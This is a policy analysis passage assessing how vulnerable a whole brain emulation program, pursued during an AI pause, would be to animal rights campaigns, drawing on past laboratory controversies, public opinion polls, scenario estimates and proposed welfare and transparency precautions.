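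Government support matters too, but it can disappear. The British government overruled its own inspector to support the Cambridge laboratory, and changed the law before Oxford's laboratory was finished. In the United States, the NIH funded chimpanzee research and later ended it, and The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026) describes federal moves to wind down monkey research as well.

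These eight cases cannot show how likely a campaign is to succeed, because they are well known for their dramatic events and leave out laboratories that nobody protested against. Ärzte gegen Tierversuche lists 14 institutions in Germany that still experiment on primates, most of which have never had a campaign as large as the one in Tübingen. Other projects may have ended quietly because a university did not want trouble, and nobody would have recorded them.

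Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate the power of campaigns. Activists need victories to show their donors, and scientists who want police protection or new laws need to show that they are in danger. Cruelty Free International's *Laboratory ends monkey brain research* told supporters, "No more monkeys will suffer thanks to you". That was true of one laboratory in Tübingen, but its former director now runs a primate center in Shanghai.

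## Judging how exposed the program would be

No campaign has targeted a whole brain emulation program, so anyone judging the danger has to infer it from campaigns against other laboratories and from opinion polls. These suggest that a program using only mice would meet about as much protest as any other large mouse laboratory, which is usually not much. Experiments on monkeys with implants would attract far more protest, and the program's purpose would make them harder to defend.

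### What would attract campaigners

Monkeys make up only about one in 2,000 laboratory animals but cause by far the most controversy, according to The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging*, from July 2021. The undercover caretaker in Tübingen filmed about 100 hours over six months, and German television showed only part of it. A campaign against an emulation program might not need film of a sick animal, because a healthy macaque sitting in a chair with its head bolted in place is disturbing to see, however good its veterinary care.

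Haste makes welfare failures more likely. EMDT's *Feds Probe Neuralink Over Animal Testing Practices* recounts a Reuters report that human error had spoiled four Neuralink experiments on 86 pigs and two monkeys. One employee complained to colleagues about "hack jobs" in surgery. The Business Standard's *Musk's Neuralink faces federal probe, employee backlash over animal tests* says Reuters had seen dozens of company documents and interviewed more than 20 current and former employees. According to Mezha.Media, Neuralink had passed every federal inspection up to that point, so a clean inspection record did not protect it from scrutiny.

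A crash program might be under even more pressure than Neuralink was. Staff who believe they must finish before a catastrophe may be tempted to cut short a monkey's recovery. Others who share that belief may decide that botched surgery is ruining the program and call a reporter.

Putting the work at a few large sites would give campaigners an obvious target. It would also put the mouse experiments at risk, as happened at Oxford, where the contractor's withdrawal delayed a laboratory meant mainly for mice.

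The program's exposure also depends on who funds it. A rich private funder can keep paying during a scandal, as Elon Musk did, but the press will cover the funder too. Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Neuralink's Cruel Brain Experiments* lists years of press coverage, including a 2023 report that lawmakers wanted the US financial regulator to investigate claims about the implant's safety. If somebody who had grown rich from AI funded emulation, critics would ask what that person stood to gain.

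A government funder has to answer to voters, and opposition to animal research now comes from both sides of politics. Greenstone (2025), in *Trump administration might shut down University of Washington's Primate Research Center*, writes that the animal rights movement was once associated mainly with the American left, but that President Trump's second administration has closed an animal laboratory in West Virginia and canceled nearly $28 million in funding for others.

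The program would also lack patients who could speak for it. *Neurotech's Ancestors* cites Cavuoto's account of Scott Imbrie, a paralyzed man who controls a robotic limb through a brain implant and defends the monkey research behind it by calling himself "living proof that the reward outweighs the risk." If emulation helped prevent an AI catastrophe, nobody could identify the people it had saved.

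### Public opinion on animal research

Gallup has asked Americans every year since 2001 whether medical testing on animals is morally acceptable or morally wrong. The share who called it acceptable fell from 65% in 2001 to 47% in 2025 (Baptist Standard, *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues*, 2025), and then to a record low of 45% in May 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that opinion is nearly evenly split and that Republicans are eight points more accepting than Democrats. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 randomly selected adults by telephone, with a margin of error of four points. The two-point drop since 2025 could therefore be chance, but the 20-point fall since 2001 is much too large to be.

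The table shortens the questions.

| Place and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2026 | Is medical testing on animals morally acceptable? | 45% yes |
| United States, June 2026 | Which health problems justify animal research if there is no other way to study them? | Cancer 56%, brain and nervous system 50%, never okay 25% |
| Britain, March to April 2016 | Can you accept animal research for medical purposes if there is no alternative? | 65% yes |
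| Britain, 2016 | Which animals is it acceptable to use? | Rats 48%, monkeys under 20% |
| EU, 2010 | Should scientists be free to study animals like mice to learn about human health problems? | 66% yes, 18% no |
| EU, 2010 | Should they be free to experiment on dogs and monkeys to help with such problems? | 44% yes, 37% no |
| France, September 2025 | Is it ever acceptable to use this animal for science or medicine? | Mice and rats 74%, monkeys 48% |

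The June 2026 figures come from an online Ipsos survey of 2,011 adults, reported in *Public Release Survey Findings and Methodology* (2026). The survey's examples of brain and nervous system problems were all medical, such as Alzheimer's disease and blindness. Soffes (2026), in *Inside the Poll Built to Save an Oregon Primate Lab*, points out that the sponsor is a coalition formed to stop the Oregon primate center from becoming a sanctuary, and that the respondents had volunteered to take surveys. Soffes works for a group that opposes animal research, but both points are fair.

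The British figures are ten years old and come from face-to-face interviews with 987 people, described in Ipsos' *Attitudes to animal research in 2016* and *Public attitudes to animal research in 2016*. The EU figures, from Eurobarometer's *Science and Technology*, are even older, but they show how much countries differ. Acceptance of experiments on dogs and monkeys ranged from 65% in Spain to 29% in Luxembourg.

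Campaign groups get very different results by asking about the future. In Savanta's *Animal Research Poll* (2023), carried out for Eurogroup for Animals in late 2022, 77% of 10,706 people in ten European countries wanted the European Commission and member states to plan a coordinated move to science without animals. World Animals Voice's *77% of EU citizens want a transition to non-animal science* (2023) attributes this view to EU citizens, although two of the ten countries, Norway and Switzerland, are not in the EU. In an earlier EU poll for another campaign group, Savanta's *Animal Testing in the EU* (2020), 66% agreed that the EU should end all animal testing immediately.

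In September 2024, 80% of 2,205 US adults agreed that the government should commit to a plan to phase out animal experiments, according to the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Americans' Attitudes Toward Animal Experimentation Shift Dramatically Since 2018* (2024). But 53% of respondents in the June 2026 survey accepted animal research where no reliable animal-free method exists. Many people probably want animal experiments to end eventually but tolerate some of them now.

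Public support for animal experiments depends heavily on how a poll words the question. In an older British poll for New Scientist, 64% of people opposed the experiments when asked without any introduction. Faunalytics' *Attitudes Towards Experimentation On Live Animals* reports that a preamble about medical progress produced a slim majority in favor, a swing of 22 points. An emulation program could not honestly use that preamble.

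The French poll is the most useful for this program because it distinguishes between purposes as well as species. Ipsos' *Les Français et la recherche animale* (2025) surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 and over. It found that 65% thought animal research was justified to find more effective treatments, but only 48% thought it was justified to understand the human body better.

Most of the 48% who accepted using monkeys attached conditions. Only 4% found it always acceptable, and another 11% accepted it for biological and medical research in general if no other animal or method would do. The rest would allow it only for research on disabling or fatal human diseases (19%) or to find drugs for the monkeys' own species (14%). About 15% of French people would therefore accept a monkey study done as basic brain research, compared with 38% for mice and rats.

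None of these pollsters asked about animal experiments for AI safety, so the closest evidence is indirect. When Ipsos asked French people to choose up to three goals they most wanted science to achieve, 69% chose curing cancer and 5% chose developing AI, which came last of 11. Preventing a disaster caused by AI is a different goal and might be more popular. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey about brain implants, 77% of Americans favored using them to help paralyzed people move, but only 25% favored using them to search the internet by thought, so people who accept a technology for patients may reject it for other uses.

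A program should commission its own poll before it orders any monkeys. It should state the purpose plainly, ask about mice and monkeys separately, and publish the results even if they are unfavorable. The poll would cost very little compared with one monkey study.

### The case that exposure is low

Almost 99% of the animals in the middle estimate are mice, about 6,500 of them against 88 monkeys. Mice attract few campaigns, and some institutions now publicise how many they use. Across Britain, 99% of procedures in 2025 were on mice, fish, rats and birds. In the press release *Ten organisations carried out half of all animal research in Great Britain* (2026), the University of Manchester names itself as one of the ten, which it is unlikely to have done if it expected protests over its mice.

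Monkeys also draw more attention than mice at the University of Washington. The university had about 161,000 mice and nearly 1,000 monkeys in 2024, Greenstone reports, but PETA wants to close its monkey center, along with the six other national primate centers.

Governments have also protected research they thought was vital, as Britain did at Cambridge and Oxford. A government that had agreed to an AI pause would believe that advanced AI was very dangerous. If it also saw emulation as a way out of the pause, it might defend the program at least as firmly. The Economist quotes Treue's view that China already treats research monkeys as a strategic resource.

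Supporters could add that emulation might eventually spare millions of laboratory animals. This argument would probably persuade few opponents, because the benefit is decades away and emulated animals might suffer too.

The argument about mice is convincing, so campaigners would probably pose little threat to a program that didn't use monkeys. The argument about governments is weaker, because the NIH paid for chimpanzee research for decades and then abandoned it. A government might defend monkey experiments as long as emulation seemed likely to work, but the program would be most vulnerable after a few bad results.

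### If the monkey work stops in the third year

Suppose the program applies for approval of its monkey work at the end of its first year. Halfway through the third year, a caretaker gives footage of a macaque with an infected implant to a broadcaster, and the host university permanently stops all monkey experiments. The table gives rough guesses about what follows under each of the three options for monkeys.

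| Option | What the program loses | Delay to a human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| No monkeys | Nothing | None |
| Small validation study | Up to 16 monkeys and its only test in a living primate | None if it skips the test, about 1.5 to 3 years if it starts again elsewhere |
| Full monkey emulation | About 400 monkeys and many unfinished recordings | About 3 to 8 years if it starts again |

How much data the small study could have collected before the university stopped the work depends on its timetable. If the monkeys only had to watch pictures and everything went well, recording would have begun eight months after the application, leaving ten months to collect data. On the ordinary timetable, the first recording would have been due two weeks after that stop, so the program would have trained monkeys and operated on them without recording anything.

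A brain that has already been fixed can still go to the microscopes, provided the program owns the tissue and has permission to move it. Losing a living monkey with months of recordings is worse, because campaigners will want it sent to a sanctuary, and the program will then be unable to map its brain. The program should therefore study the monkeys in batches of four, finishing each batch before operating on the next. At a success rate of one in four, each batch would yield one usable dataset on average. This takes longer than working on all 16 at once, but the program would not risk losing everything on the same day.

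To start again, the program would have to find a new partner, which might take six months, and then spend eight to 27 months on approval, delivery, training and surgery. It could instead save that time by going straight to human brains, without testing its mouse rules in a living primate.

A full monkey emulation would be set back most. If the program was buying its 816 monkeys evenly over five years, it would have bought about 400 by the halfway point, at a cost of $8 million to $20 million. Buying replacements from other breeders and training them might take two years, and repeating the lost recordings another one or two. If no breeder could supply enough monkeys, the program would have to wait about five years for its own colony. Some of the microscopes bought for the monkey brain could be imaging a human one by then, so not all of the money would be wasted.

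The damage could spread to the mice if both species were in the same building. In the middle case, the program breeds about 3,200 mice a year, including those it never uses. A six-month stop at every site could leave up to 1,600 of them too old for their experiments, and breeders would have to replace them.

### Whether a scandal could hurt the AI pause

Opponents of the pause could say that governments had held back AI systems that might cure diseases while paying scientists to drill into monkeys' skulls. They could also say that more capable AI would replace animal experiments, so the pause was keeping animals in laboratories. Some of the public would be receptive. In the June 2026 Ipsos survey, 29% of Americans agreed that AI can replace biomedical animal research now, and 33% disagreed.

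The attack would be partly unfair, because a pause on frontier systems need not stop work on specialized models that predict how a drug behaves. But the attack would still be hard to answer on television during a scandal.

The film would do more damage if the pause and the emulation program were closely connected. Experiments on a few monkeys in Germany would be unlikely to end a pause that rested on an agreement between the United States and China. The danger to the pause would be much greater if the same politicians ran both projects, if they had told voters that the pause would give time to build emulations, or if the film appeared weeks before a vote on extending the pause.

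A rough calculation shows why even a small effect matters. It reuses the 2026 memo's figures, a 10-point cut in the risk of catastrophe and a half-point rise in the chance of having emulations in time. During a pause, the benefit would be:

0.10 × 0.005 = 0.0005, or five in 10,000

Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the program causes a major scandal, that the scandal makes the pause one percentage point more likely to collapse, and that a collapse raises the risk of catastrophe by 10 points. The expected harm is:

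0.10 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

The scandal would cancel a fifth of the benefit, or all of it if the scandal made a collapse five percentage points more likely. These inputs are guesses. But the monkey experiments would provide only part of the program's benefit and create most of its risk of scandal, so they look considerably worse in this calculation than the program as a whole.

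The pause and the program should therefore have separate leaders, budgets and laws. Politicians should not justify the pause by promising an emulation. Separating the two would remove some of the program's political protection, since a government could keep the pause and drop the emulation.

### Precautions and their costs

The program should publish its animal numbers every year, including mice bred but not used, monkeys that died after surgery, and operations that failed. In Britain, 69 research institutions and funders voluntarily shared their 2025 statistics. *International Transparency Frameworks on Animal Research* (Leech, 2026) describes agreements in several countries in which institutions promise to be open, though the law doesn't require it. Publishing needs only a few staff. It gives campaigners exact figures to quote, but they may get the figures anyway. A former scientist at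 the Washington primate center who now works for PETA used a public records request to obtain a critical report on the center.

Outside inspection would disrupt the work more, because inspectors need to arrive without warning and have the power to stop an experiment, which could ruin a recording session or delay a batch of monkeys by weeks. It is still worth having, and polls suggest that the public would trust veterinarians and animal protection groups to do it more than scientists or officials. In France, 69% of people trust veterinarians to inform them objectively about animal research and 66% trust animal protection groups, compared with 57% for scientists and 28% for government ministries. In the United States, 62% support biomedical animal research when veterinarians oversee it. The program could let a moderate animal protection group nominate one of its veterinary inspectors. The group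 might refuse or publish something embarrassing, but an inspector chosen entirely by neuroscientists would convince few people outside the field.

Proving each stage before starting the next takes time, which is scarce in a crash program. If the pause has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, there is about a 10% chance that it ends while the program waits two years for mouse results before using monkeys. The program can still map fixed brains, improve its software and test human tissue during those years. Waiting would also mean the program never has to explain to a reporter why it operated on monkeys before the method worked in mice, which would be the hardest question to answer.

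Using more than one site protects against a local closure, but duplicating staff and equipment is expensive for a study of 16 monkeys, and each added site is another place where something can go wrong. A better precaution for the small study is a standby agreement with a second laboratory, plus copies of all data kept outside the first. Mouse work should have several sites from the start, none of them in the same building as the monkeys.

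The most valuable precaution is to design the program so that it can succeed without monkeys. It would pay for work on slices of human brain tissue and recordings from patients from the beginning, and no later stage would have to wait for a monkey result. This duplicates some work and means relying on weaker tests. It also makes approval for a monkey study harder to get in Europe, where an authority could ask why the program needs monkeys if it can manage without them. If there is no good answer, the program should drop the monkey study.

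A program that buys monkeys should set aside money for their lifelong care before the first operation. Macaques can live for 30 years, and without this reserve, a program that ran out of money after a scandal would have to kill healthy animals while the press was covering it.

### Early signs of trouble

The Washington primate center had several warnings before its future came into question. Greenstone reports that a 2024 advisory report described "organizational dysfunction bordering on chaos" and found that half of the junior animal care staff left each year. A federal inspection found the center at fault after a macaque died during a cranial implant. Its breeding facility in Arizona had to stop shipments for six months because monkeys had arrived in poor health, and the center's director was dismissed. The same advisory report praised the center's science and standards of animal care,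 and the center's new director, Deborah Fuller, says procedures rarely go wrong, but a single bad operation can cause a scandal even where care is good on average.

An emulation program should watch for the same things, and for others that come from working fast:

- Animal care staff leave faster than the program can train replacements.
- Laboratories repeat experiments because of avoidable mistakes.
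- Infections around implants become more common from one batch to the next.
- Managers overrule a veterinarian to meet a deadline.
- Staff complain in writing and nobody replies.
- Campaign groups start asking for surgical records.

The program should decide in advance which warning signs will stop new operations, because managers in a hurry will be inclined to explain each one away. For example, two serious infections in a batch of four monkeys could automatically halt new operations until an outside veterinarian found the cause.

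Before the first operation, the program should also ask the host university's president to explain the monkey study in public. If the president won't do so while nothing has gone wrong, the university is unlikely to defend the study after a caretaker's film has been shown on television.
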